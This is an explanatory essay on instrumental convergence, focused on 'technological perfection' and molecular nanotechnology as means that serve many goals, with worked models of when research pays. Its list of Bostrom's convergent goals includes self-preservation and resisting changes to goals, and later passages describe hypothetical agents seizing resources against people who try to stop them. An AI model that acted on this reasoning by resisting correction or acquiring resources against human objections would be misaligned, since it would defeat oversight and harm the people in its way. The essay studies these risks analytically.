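# Better technology and molecular nanotechnology as means to almost any goal

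## Final goals, instrumental goals and the claim that means converge

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess will both usually do better if they stay in existence, understand their surroundings and have energy, materials and good tools. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the claim and listed five kinds of means he thought it applied to.

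Better technology, which Bostrom calls "technological perfection", is one of the five instrumental goals. His examples include molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that would build products by positioning each atom or molecular building block. He thought that this capability, or an even more capable way of making things, would probably serve an "extremely wide range of final goals". He was mainly interested in artificial agents much more intelligent than people, whose goals might be hard to know in advance. But the reasoning applies to anything that chooses means to ends, and he takes many of his examples from human life.

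### Ends and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Some writers say "terminal" where Bostrom says "final". For example, a woman who buys a plane ticket to visit her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the ticket only because it gets her there. If her sister decides to come to her instead, she has no use for the ticket beyond its refund. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful, not because they enjoy making it.

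An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without having a separate urge for it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), illustrates this with plane tickets. Everyone on an airplane has a ticket, but it would be silly to conclude that passengers must have a ticket-buying drive. They wanted to go somewhere and saw that a ticket would get them there. Natural selection did give humans some separate appetites for useful things, such as curiosity, but an artificial agent could seek knowledge without one, simply by working out that knowledge would help.

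### Expected utility

The standard model of an agent that picks means to ends comes from economics. The agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and a set of probabilities, which express its beliefs about what each action would lead to. The expected utility of an action is its probability-weighted value:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

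Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to fetch a carton of milk as soon as possible, and it can make only one trip. Milk in ten minutes has a utility of 1, milk in half an hour has a utility of 0.6, and no milk has a utility of 0. The corner shop is a ten-minute trip but has milk only half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The supermarket takes half an hour and has milk 95 percent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the agent goes there.

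Now suppose the agent has a telephone and can call the corner shop first without losing any time. Half the time it learns that there is milk and collects a utility of 1; otherwise it goes to the supermarket and expects 0.57. The average is 0.785, so the call is worth 0.215 to the agent, even if it doesn't value telephones for their own sake. Bostrom describes the value of information as the difference between what the best decisions yield with and without it, so information that would change no decision is worth nothing on this measure.

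In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that we should expect a machine to maximize expected utility because failing to do so wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by his own standards. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and a theorem of microeconomics implies that an agent without them behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.

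Bostrom is more cautious. An agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it expects to meet no such bookmaker, it loses little by leaving the inconsistencies alone and saves the effort of fixing them. The convergence claim can still hold, because it only requires agents to be good at working out what would serve their goals and to act on the answer, which takes much less than perfect consistency.

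### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pairs the convergence claim with his orthogonality thesis, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, a possible agent can fall more or less anywhere on it. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

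Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. That indifference may be irrational, but the man could still plan superbly around it, and his planning is what matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if a truly rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that takes and still be a formidable planner.

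Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very dim system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is possible, and adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to the much bolder one that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation in the machines people will actually build. The criticism is fair against anyone who treats a possible outcome as likely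 just because it is possible. Bostrom needs only the modest claim to set up convergence. If intelligence does not settle an agent's goals, then knowing that a machine is intelligent is not enough to predict what it will do.

Bostrom has in mind superintelligences, systems far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and research. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he ruled out the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. He also ruled out corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

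### The convergence thesis

Bostrom sees at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If someone made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. And if we don't know what its designers intended or whether it was copied from a human brain, we can still ask what would be useful to it whatever its goal.

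The convergence thesis is his answer to that last question. He argues that achieving some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of getting what it finally wants "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those instrumental goals. Just before this formal statement, he puts the idea more strongly, referring to "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal. The formal version is more careful, and both of its "wide range" qualifiers matter.

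Being useful for many goals is a separate condition from being useful in many situations. A lifeboat is useful to passengers whatever their goals, but only when the ship is sinking. Bostrom illustrates how much situations matter with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The larva benefits from that brainpower during the search, but afterwards the benefit is too small to justify maintaining it. Similarly, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

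Arbital's article illustrates convergence with explorers on a distant planet who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They do not know what it is for, but they conclude that somebody built it deliberately, because moving materials and energy efficiently would serve so many purposes. A maker of diamonds and a maker of paperclips want very different end products, but the best way to transport energy is probably much the same for both.

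The article also proposes a more exact meaning for "a wide range." It divides all the plans open to an agent into those that include some means X and those that do not. It then considers the best plan for each of a large class of goals that short computer programs could specify (Arbital suggests programs of 20 to 1,000 bits, excluding any that would be impractical to compute). X is convergent if at least 90 percent of those best plans appear to include it. Arbital acknowledges that the 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and because nobody has counted the plans, the verdict rests on intuition about what they would contain. The definition does make clear that the claim concerns most goals and allows exceptions. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors will not build superconducting cables, however useful they are to other agents.

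Bostrom's five categories are these:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can usually do more for its goals than one that is not.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
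- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time are the raw material of nearly any project.

Bostrom's strongest forms of the argument also assume that the agent is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival that can set policy for the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had introduced the term with a much broader meaning than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom's remark about molecular nanotechnology concerns a superintelligent singleton, and the assumption matters there because nobody can stop such an agent, outbid it or get what it wants first. He concedes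 that when powerful agents may have rivals, strategic considerations complicate their instrumental reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

### Four agents

Two agents from Bostrom's paper provide concrete cases for testing the argument. One cares only about computing digits of pi, and the other wants to make as many paperclips as it can. Neither will ever finish, since there is always another digit or paperclip. Even the pi agent needs matter and energy, because it needs computers to calculate the digits. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that filling the world with factories would suit an agent of this kind, as well as one that wanted to make diamonds or guard a button.

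The other two challenge the thesis more, and neither appears in Bostrom's paper. A forest agent's final goal is to keep one particular forest standing and undisturbed. Like the first pair, it has a long future to consider, so it has reason to preserve itself and its goal. But some resources are off limits to it. As Arbital remarks, if a certain oak tree is very valuable to you, you will not cut it down for the wood, no matter how many other possible goals that would serve.

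The milk agent described earlier wants one carton as soon as possible, and its goal ends when the milk arrives. It still has some reason to stay intact until then. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" about a coffee-fetching robot, which would step out of the way of a truck without any fear of death. They add that the robot might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would, if that were somehow the best way to get the coffee delivered. The milk agent also has to consider how many minutes each means would take.

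An agent with a small goal may still make large plans. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, each time becoming very slightly more certain that there are 32. It would stop only if checking had some downside for it or if it had something better to do.

### From Omohundro to Bostrom

The reasoning predates its name. In September 2007, Omohundro told the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, to think of self-improving systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility. His paper of the same year, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, derives four "drives" from that picture: efficiency (under which he already included building with atomic precision), self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. At the summit, he gave the example of a chess machine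 that seeks the resources in space: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship."

Omohundro published the better-known statement of the claim a few months later, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The paper defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Bostrom credits the two papers as pioneering and says his own has the same underlying idea, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He observes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

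Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis and the five categories to a much wider readership. Yudkowsky and Soares give a recent version in *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of their supplement, where they expect a superintelligence to want to push its technology to physical limits. Bostrom's 2012 account of technological perfection is more guarded and begins with drawbacks as well as benefits.

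## What technological perfection means

Bostrom defines better technology, at its simplest, as "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". The inputs might be steel, electricity, working hours or computer memory. The outputs are whatever the agent values, so a machine that is a great advance for one agent may be worthless to another.

He says that an agent made of software might want more efficient algorithms, because its mental functions would then run faster on the hardware it already has. An agent that has to build things might want better engineering, to make a wider range of structures more quickly and reliably, using less energy and fewer or cheaper materials. The agent that computes digits of pi would probably improve its algorithms first, while the paperclip maker would probably start by improving its machines.

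Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, counts as technology any useful information that people can pass on through culture, whether or not it involves equipment. By this definition, a committee that finds a quicker way to settle disputes has improved its technology. His examples include tractors and machine guns, but also language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of procedure for meetings.

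It is not always obvious which of two technologies is more efficient. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gives the example of a trade-off between a program's size and its speed. A programmer can make a program faster by storing the answers to questions that come up often. At the extreme, the program becomes a table of answers, which is very fast but takes up a huge amount of memory. Compressing the program saves memory but slows it down, because the computer must spend time unpacking it. Which version an agent prefers depends on whether it is short of memory or time. Only a program that is both smaller and faster is an improvement for everyone who needs to do that task.

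### The handloom weavers

People who promote a new technology are often dismayed when others don't share their enthusiasm. Bostrom warns them against assuming that those who disagree are ignorant or irrational. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers expected the looms to make their skills obsolete. He thinks the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the machines.

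Some invented figures show how both sides could be right. Suppose a hand weaver earns ten shillings a week by making ten yards of cloth. A mechanized loom lets one worker make a hundred yards for the same ten shillings, so the labor in each yard costs a tenth of what it did. If the price of weaving falls in step, the hand weaver's ten yards now earn him one shilling a week. This is a tenfold gain in efficiency for the mill owner, who counts wages as an input, but a loss of nine-tenths for the weaver, who counts them as the output of his work.

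Bostrom concludes that "technological perfection" can be a widely shared goal only in a special sense. We have to consider a technology in its social setting and judge its advantages and disadvantages by the final goals of a specified agent. The disadvantages include having to obtain the technology, learn to use it, and fit it in with what the agent already has.

On Bostrom's account, each agent has its own set of technologies to improve and may have good reason to stop before perfecting them. This leaves rather little of the ordinary meaning of "perfection", which suggests a single set of technologies that every agent would want to develop as far as possible. The forest agent would like sensors that detect fires sooner, but has no use for a better chainsaw. The milk agent wants its carton within minutes, so it will probably use whatever technology is already available.

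The claim could also become empty. If "better" means "better for this agent's goals, with all downsides included", then of course any competent planner has a reason to want better technology. Even then, the claim implies that agents will sometimes put effort into improving their tools instead of using the ones they have. But the more interesting claim is that the *same* technologies would be better for agents with very different goals, and this could turn out to be false.

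Bostrom makes that claim about the superintelligent singleton. He thinks it would probably want molecular nanotechnology and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The weavers' problem is also simpler when predicting what a singleton would do. Its inventions might still harm people, but this would affect its choices only if it cared about those people or they could get in its way.

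### Omohundro's efficiency drive

Omohundro had reached a similar idea five years earlier by thinking about resources. He lists four basic physical ones: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. A lake at the same temperature as its surroundings, for example, contains a lot of heat, but an engine can't run on it. A machine can better achieve its goals by acquiring more of these resources, or by wasting less as it does the same tasks with the resources it already has. Omohundro calls the tendency to waste less the efficiency drive.

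Some of the savings require no invention. Suppose two programs share 30 gigabytes of memory. The first takes 100/*x* seconds to run with *x* gigabytes, and the second takes 400/*y* seconds with *y* gigabytes. If they split the memory equally, the total time is about 33.3 seconds. If the first gets 10 gigabytes and the second gets 20, the total falls to 30 seconds. At that point an extra gigabyte would save about one second in either program, so moving memory from one to the other no longer helps. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. At the best allocation, a little more of a resource adds the same benefit wherever it goes. He applies the same reasoning to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to which memories a machine should keep.

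Other savings depend on finding a better method. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observes that discovering such an improvement and putting it in place takes resources only once, while the benefits last for the lifetime of the system. The agent therefore has a reason to find improvements early. Suppose the pi agent has a thousand days to compute and could find an algorithm that is 10 percent faster. It gains a hundred days' worth of digits at the old speed if it has the algorithm from the first day, but only ten if it finds the algorithm with a hundred days left.

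Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that a system that improves its algorithms has "better performance forever". That is too strong as a general rule, because a trick that speeds up one computer chip may be useless on its successor, and an agent may no longer need to do the task it has learned to do well. The argument works best for improvements that remain useful when the hardware and the task change.

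The efficiency drive applies to physical structures as well as software. The abstract of Omohundro's 2007 paper lists atomically precise structures, reversible computation and "the virtualization of the physical" among its results. He argues for atomic precision mainly on energy grounds. In an ordinary solid, nobody knows exactly where each atom is or which bonds hold it in place, so taking the solid apart or putting it together wastes some energy as heat. A machine with a complete map of the atoms could predict how each bond would behave. If it brought two atoms together slowly enough, it could capture and store the energy released by the new bond, much as some cars recover energy when they brake. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that, in principle, this meant there was no minimum amount of heat that building something had to produce.

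Omohundro then described a manufacturing system that the engineer Eric Drexler had designed to work with atomic precision. Drexler, who was in the room, interrupted to say that Omohundro was giving the device too much credit. He said it could make a very broad class of working systems, but there were many limits on what it could build, and it would certainly not work reversibly. Omohundro's point about heat therefore concerns an ideal that Drexler did not claim even his own design could reach.

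Virtualization means replacing a physical thing with a computation that serves the same purpose. For example, an engineer can test a bridge design by building the bridge and loading it until it collapses, or by simulating the collapse for the price of some electricity. Omohundro gives no detailed argument here, saying only that the economic pressure to make things virtual is tremendous and that he doesn't like the trend. How much an agent would virtualize depends on its goal. Digits of pi are as good in a computer's memory as on paper, but the forest agent wants to protect a real forest, so a simulated one would be no substitute, although simulated fires might help it decide where to put firebreaks.

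### The cost of erasing a bit

Reversible computation gets around a physical limit on computers. According to Omohundro, people in the 1960s thought that every computational operation had to use some minimum amount of energy, but in the 1970s they realized that the minimum applies only to erasing information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, which turns two possible states into one and leaves no trace in memory of the earlier value. The laws of thermodynamics require the computer to give off heat when it loses this information.

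Landauer's principle, which takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the minimum:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the calculation is:

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one meter, can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 kelvin, however good the hardware. The minimum energy per bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 150 kelvin could erase twice as many bits with the same joule. On Earth, however, refrigerating the computer would also take energy.

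Ordinary computers discard information all the time. One of their basic operations, called AND, takes two bits and returns 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from the result alone. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work backwards from the result to the inputs. But the intermediate results fill up its memory, and erasing them would use the energy that reversible computing is meant to save.

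In the solution Omohundro describes, the computer runs the whole calculation forwards, keeping the working, and copies the answer into a separate part of its memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. Only the copying has to use up energy. Suppose a calculation would normally discard a billion bits on the way to an answer of a hundred bits. The minimum energy for erasing a billion bits at 300 kelvin is about 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules. If the reversible version uses energy only for the hundred bits of the answer, its minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, ten million times less. But the computer has to do the calculation twice, store the working in the meantime and run slowly enough to avoid wasting energy in other ways, so an agent with plenty of energy and little time might reasonably decide against it.

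Omohundro describes one of Drexler's designs, a computer made of molecular mechanical parts that would do a billion arithmetic operations a second on 60 nanowatts. That is 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, about 21,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit at 300 kelvin. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single arithmetic operation handles many bits. Nobody had built the machine, and the figures come from a design that Omohundro considered conservative. By his account, ten billion of these processors would fit into about a cubic millimeter. Together they would draw 600 watts, so they would need more space to get rid of their heat.

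### Technological maturity

If physics limits what technology can do, improvement must eventually slow down and stop. Technological maturity is a state in which productive capability and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Reaching any one limit is not enough. A civilization whose computers came close to the Landauer minimum would not be technologically mature if it still could not cure common diseases.

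Software has limits too. Omohundro cites a 2002 theoretical result by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who described a single program that could solve any well-defined problem. If the problem is large enough, the program takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program. It spends most of its time running the best method it has found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that another method is faster. Omohundro says the result isn't directly practical, but it suggests that cleverer programming can bring only limited further gains on very large problems.

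On whether anyone would ever reach maturity, Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Because the conjecture is about basic capabilities, it doesn't require anyone to invent every possible gadget. If two quite different machines could each provide cheap travel to other planets, one of them would be enough.

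Bostrom argues that choices about research affect the order in which capabilities arrive more than they affect which ones eventually arrive. If governments decline to fund a line of research for a century, progress elsewhere may open an indirect route to the same capability. Or scientific instruments and general understanding may improve so much that even a tiny effort along the neglected route will be enough.

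Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. He adds that someone could accept the conjecture and still doubt that research will continue for long enough.

The possibility that nobody ever develops a feasible technology is more serious if there is a singleton. In a world of many competing countries and companies, a technology that one of them avoids may appeal to another, but a singleton could keep everyone from developing it. Bostrom suggests that a world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they also had some good uses. So the conjecture does not follow from the claim that agents have reason to seek better technology alone,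 because a stable and cautious singleton might have good reasons to leave some technologies undeveloped.

Even if the conjecture is true, it only covers what people will be able to do. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. He also prefers the term "technological development" to "progress", because "progress" implies that things are getting better.

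To find out which capabilities are on the list, Bostrom recommends what Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physics and computer simulation to study machines that nobody can build yet. The Landauer calculation is a simple example of using physics to rule something out long before engineers come near it. Showing that a complicated machine would work is harder, and Bostrom accepts that the method won't always give a clear or uncontroversial answer.

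### Technology, intelligence and resources

Bostrom's list keeps technological perfection apart from cognitive enhancement, which improves an agent's decisions, and from resource acquisition, which gives it more inputs. The simplest way to see how technology and resources fit together is to multiply them:

V = A × R

Here *R* is the quantity of resources, *A* is the amount of valued output that the agent's technology produces from each unit, and *V* is the total output. Suppose the paperclip agent has 1,000 kilograms of steel wire and makes one-gram clips. It gets 1,000 clips from each kilogram, or one million altogether. The table shows what happens if it learns to make half-gram clips, obtains twice as much wire, or does both.

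| | 1,000 kg of wire | 2,000 kg of wire |
|---|---|---|
| One-gram clips | 1 million | 2 million |
| Half-gram clips | 2 million | 4 million |

Either change alone adds one million clips, but the two together add three million, because having twice as much wire doubles the gain from making lighter clips, and vice versa. An agent with large ambitions therefore has reason to pursue both.

Better decisions multiply the total again. Suppose the agent must choose between two factory sites, one of which will flood and ruin everything. If four million clips are at stake and it has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, it can expect 2.4 million. If better judgment raises that chance to 90 percent, it can expect 3.6 million, a gain of 1.2 million. The same improvement would have added only 300,000 clips if one million had been at stake.

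The categories overlap. Bostrom's example of better technology, an algorithm that speeds up a software agent's mental functions, could equally well count as cognitive enhancement. A more intelligent agent would also be better at inventing things, and might invent better computers to run itself on. Omohundro discusses fusion reactors under resource acquisition because they would provide more energy, but by Bostrom's definition the reactor is a technology and its hydrogen fuel is a resource.

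Technology can also change how much an agent can acquire. Bostrom observes that an agent that can't efficiently gather resources or turn them into something useful may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. Ore on a distant planet has little value to an agent that can't reach it. But an agent that can build von Neumann probes could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe by building and launching just one successful probe, as long as nobody else had got there first.

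At technological maturity, *A* is about as high as it can go, so the agent has little reason to keep looking for better technology, but it could still increase *R*. Bostrom imagines a sphere of colonized space growing at some fraction of the speed of light. If it grows at a constant speed, its volume increases eightfold each time its age doubles. The growth ends when the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach.

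All of this assumes that the agent values additional output. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips needs only 32 grams of wire, even if it makes the heavier kind. If it already has a kilogram, learning to make lighter clips would take time and effort and save only wire that it has no other use for.

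## When developing better technology pays

The argument that an agent will develop a particular technology has four premises:

1. What the agent wants depends on the state of the world.
2. The technology would let the agent bring about states that it can't reach now, or reach the same states more cheaply.
3. The gain would be greater than the cost.
4. The agent can work this out and will act on it.

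If one of these is false, the argument gives no reason to expect that agent to develop that technology.

Nearly every agent meets the first condition. The exception is a system that rates all outcomes equally. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) sets such systems aside in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* because they effectively have no final goals.

Tarsney's paper also gives the second premise some mathematical support. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy open to the agent gives a "lottery", which is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. If a new tool adds lotteries without removing any, an expected-utility maximizer can't be worse off, because it can choose not to use the tool. If the tool expands the set of lotteries in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others is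 strictly better off, because it can make what it wants a little more likely.

Tarsney points out that such an agent would also accept some risk to get the wider set of options. Suppose its best plan has a utility of 0.5 without the tool and 0.8 with it, and a failed attempt to get the tool would leave it with 0. It should try if the chance of failure is below 37.5 percent, because at that point the expected utility of trying is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as going without the tool.

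These results are about power in general. Tarsney mentions money, energy and computing power as resources that might widen an agent's options in this way, and a general-purpose tool could do the same. But he warns that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, in which each option closes off something that another leaves open. Research involves such trade-offs because the steel and years an agent uses for it can't be used for anything else, so the agent loses some old options before it gains new ones.

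Some tools also have little room for improvement. Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of forks in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end, so today's forks may already be 95 percent as good as possible.

The third premise is about costs. In a 2014 summary of Bostrom's argument, written for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, John Danaher notes that an agent may prefer a less efficient method if it is cheap enough overall. A farmer with one small field might sensibly keep his spade even if a tractor would dig faster.

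On the fourth premise, Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence because he thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals. Grace replies that a system can be good at achieving something without looking for every opportunity to achieve it. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might do this reliably for years without considering whether a better vacuum cleaner would help, so it doesn't meet the fourth premise. She contrasts it with a thermostat that does meet it, one that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

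### A break-even rule

Bostrom gives no formula for comparing the benefits of a technology with its costs, but a simple invented model illustrates the trade-off. An agent has a quantity *R* of some resource, and each unit makes one unit of output. It can spend *K* units on research, after which each of the remaining units will make *g* units of output. Without research its total output is *R*. With research it is (R − K) × g, so research pays if:

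(R − K) × g > R

Dividing both sides by *g* and rearranging gives the largest share of its resources that the agent should be willing to spend:

K/R < 1 − 1/g

| Output multiplier *g* | Research pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% of resources |
| 2 | 50% of resources |
| 10 | 90% of resources |

A large improvement can justify spending most of the agent's resources. But as its technology approaches the physical limits, the multiplier for the next improvement approaches 1, and the share of resources worth spending on it falls towards zero.

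Research can also fail. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of finding a tenfold improvement and will otherwise find nothing. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the limit is 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47 percent. If the agent spends 40 percent of its resources on research, it has a 90 percent chance of producing 0.6 times as much as it would have without research, and a 10 percent chance of producing six times as much. The average is 1.14 times as much, so the project is worthwhile under the model even though it will probably leave the agent worse off.

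That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that value is proportional to output, so that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. The model also assumes that research and production use the same resource, that the agent doesn't mind waiting, that all the remaining resources benefit from the improvement, and that nobody else is selling the technology for less than it would cost to develop.

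### The four agents

The agent that computes digits of pi has a very strong reason to do research because it has so much computing to do. Suppose that finding an algorithm that is 10 percent faster takes 10,000 hours of computer time. By the break-even rule, the search is worthwhile if the agent has more than 110,000 hours of computer time available, which is about twelve and a half years on one machine. If it expects to run for a billion years, much smaller improvements are also worth seeking.

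The paperclip agent with 1,000 kilograms of wire can make one million one-gram clips. If it can learn to make half-gram clips, it should be willing to use up to 500 kilograms of wire in experiments. If the experiments take 200 kilograms, the remaining 800 will make 1.6 million clips. If they take 600, it will end up with 800,000 clips and would have done better to start production immediately.

The forest agent isn't trying to produce anything, so a better measure for it is the chance that its forest will survive. Suppose the forest has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year, and better fire sensors would halve that risk. Developing the sensors would take five years and divert workers from fire patrols, which would raise the risk to 2 percent a year in the meantime. Over a century, the forest's chance of survival is about 37 percent without the project (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 56 percent with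 it (0.98⁵ × 0.995⁹⁵). But over the first five years, the project reduces the chance of survival from 95 percent to 90 percent. The project is worthwhile only if the agent is planning more than about 15 years ahead.

The milk agent has much less time. Suppose that its errand will take 20 minutes and that it could invent something that would double its speed. The trip would then take 10 minutes, so the inventing must take less than 10. A tenfold increase in speed would cut the trip to two minutes and justify up to 18 minutes of work. But no invention that takes more than 20 minutes can help, even if it would deliver the milk instantly. Grace similarly argues that someone whose main concern is to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

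If the milk agent expected to run the same errand every day for ten years, however, it would have a reason to invent something.

### Fixed targets

The break-even rule can give the wrong answer for an agent with a fixed target. Suppose an agent needs 32 paperclips, and having 31 is no better than having none. With a kilogram of wire, it can easily make them by its present methods. But if it has only 20 grams, it will fail unless it learns to make lighter clips. If it can learn to make half-gram clips by using up 4 grams of wire, the remaining 16 grams will make exactly 32. The break-even rule would allow it to use up to 10 grams on learning, but that would leave only enough wire for 20 clips.

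A target also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose the agent with 20 grams can spend 4 of them on a project with a 1 percent chance of success. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible would refuse, because its expected total would fall from 20 to about 16. But the agent that needs 32 should accept, because it otherwise has no chance of reaching its target.

If the agent starts with 32 grams, it can be sure of reaching its target without research. Suppose the project still uses 4 grams but has a 50 percent chance of multiplying output by ten. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible would accept, because its expected total would rise from 32 to 154. The agent that needs 32 clips should refuse, because the project would lower its chance of success from 100 to 50 percent.

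Some animals seem to behave in a similar way. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites foraging studies in which animals that expected to get less food than they needed tended to prefer variable sources, while animals that expected to get enough tended to prefer reliable ones. "Satisficing" was Herbert Simon's name for aiming at an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. In the paper's model, a satisficing agent's exploration doesn't settle down when the target is too high. So an agent that only wants enough might still search for better methods indefinitely if it never finds a way to get enough.

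### Counting to 32

Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips might benefit from better technology as well as more resources, because better scales, cameras and computers would make its tests more reliable.

Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure it has succeeded, and each test cuts its remaining doubt to a tenth. The first test increases its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, the third by 0.009 and the fourth by 0.0009. The benefit shrinks but never reaches zero, so if testing uses no resources, the agent will always have a reason to continue. If each test uses resources worth as much to the agent as 0.001 percentage points of confidence, it will stop after the third.

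Bostrom says that the agent could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had "no relevant cost". For an agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips, using a city's electricity or dismantling a mountain is not in itself a relevant cost. It counts against a test only if it endangers the paperclips, perhaps because the city's residents would try to stop the agent.

A person who had to make 32 paperclips would probably count them once or twice and then stop. She has other things to do, and she would think it absurd to use so much electricity to make sure of the count. An agent that cared even a little about saving electricity would stop too. Bostrom's example shows that a small target isn't enough to keep an agent's plans small, but it depends on the agent caring about nothing else.

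### Satiable goals

However, caring about more things doesn't always help. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she doesn't want an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters. The desire to improve the world is much harder to satisfy, so someone with both desires will always have a use for more resources, even if she has plenty of oxygen.

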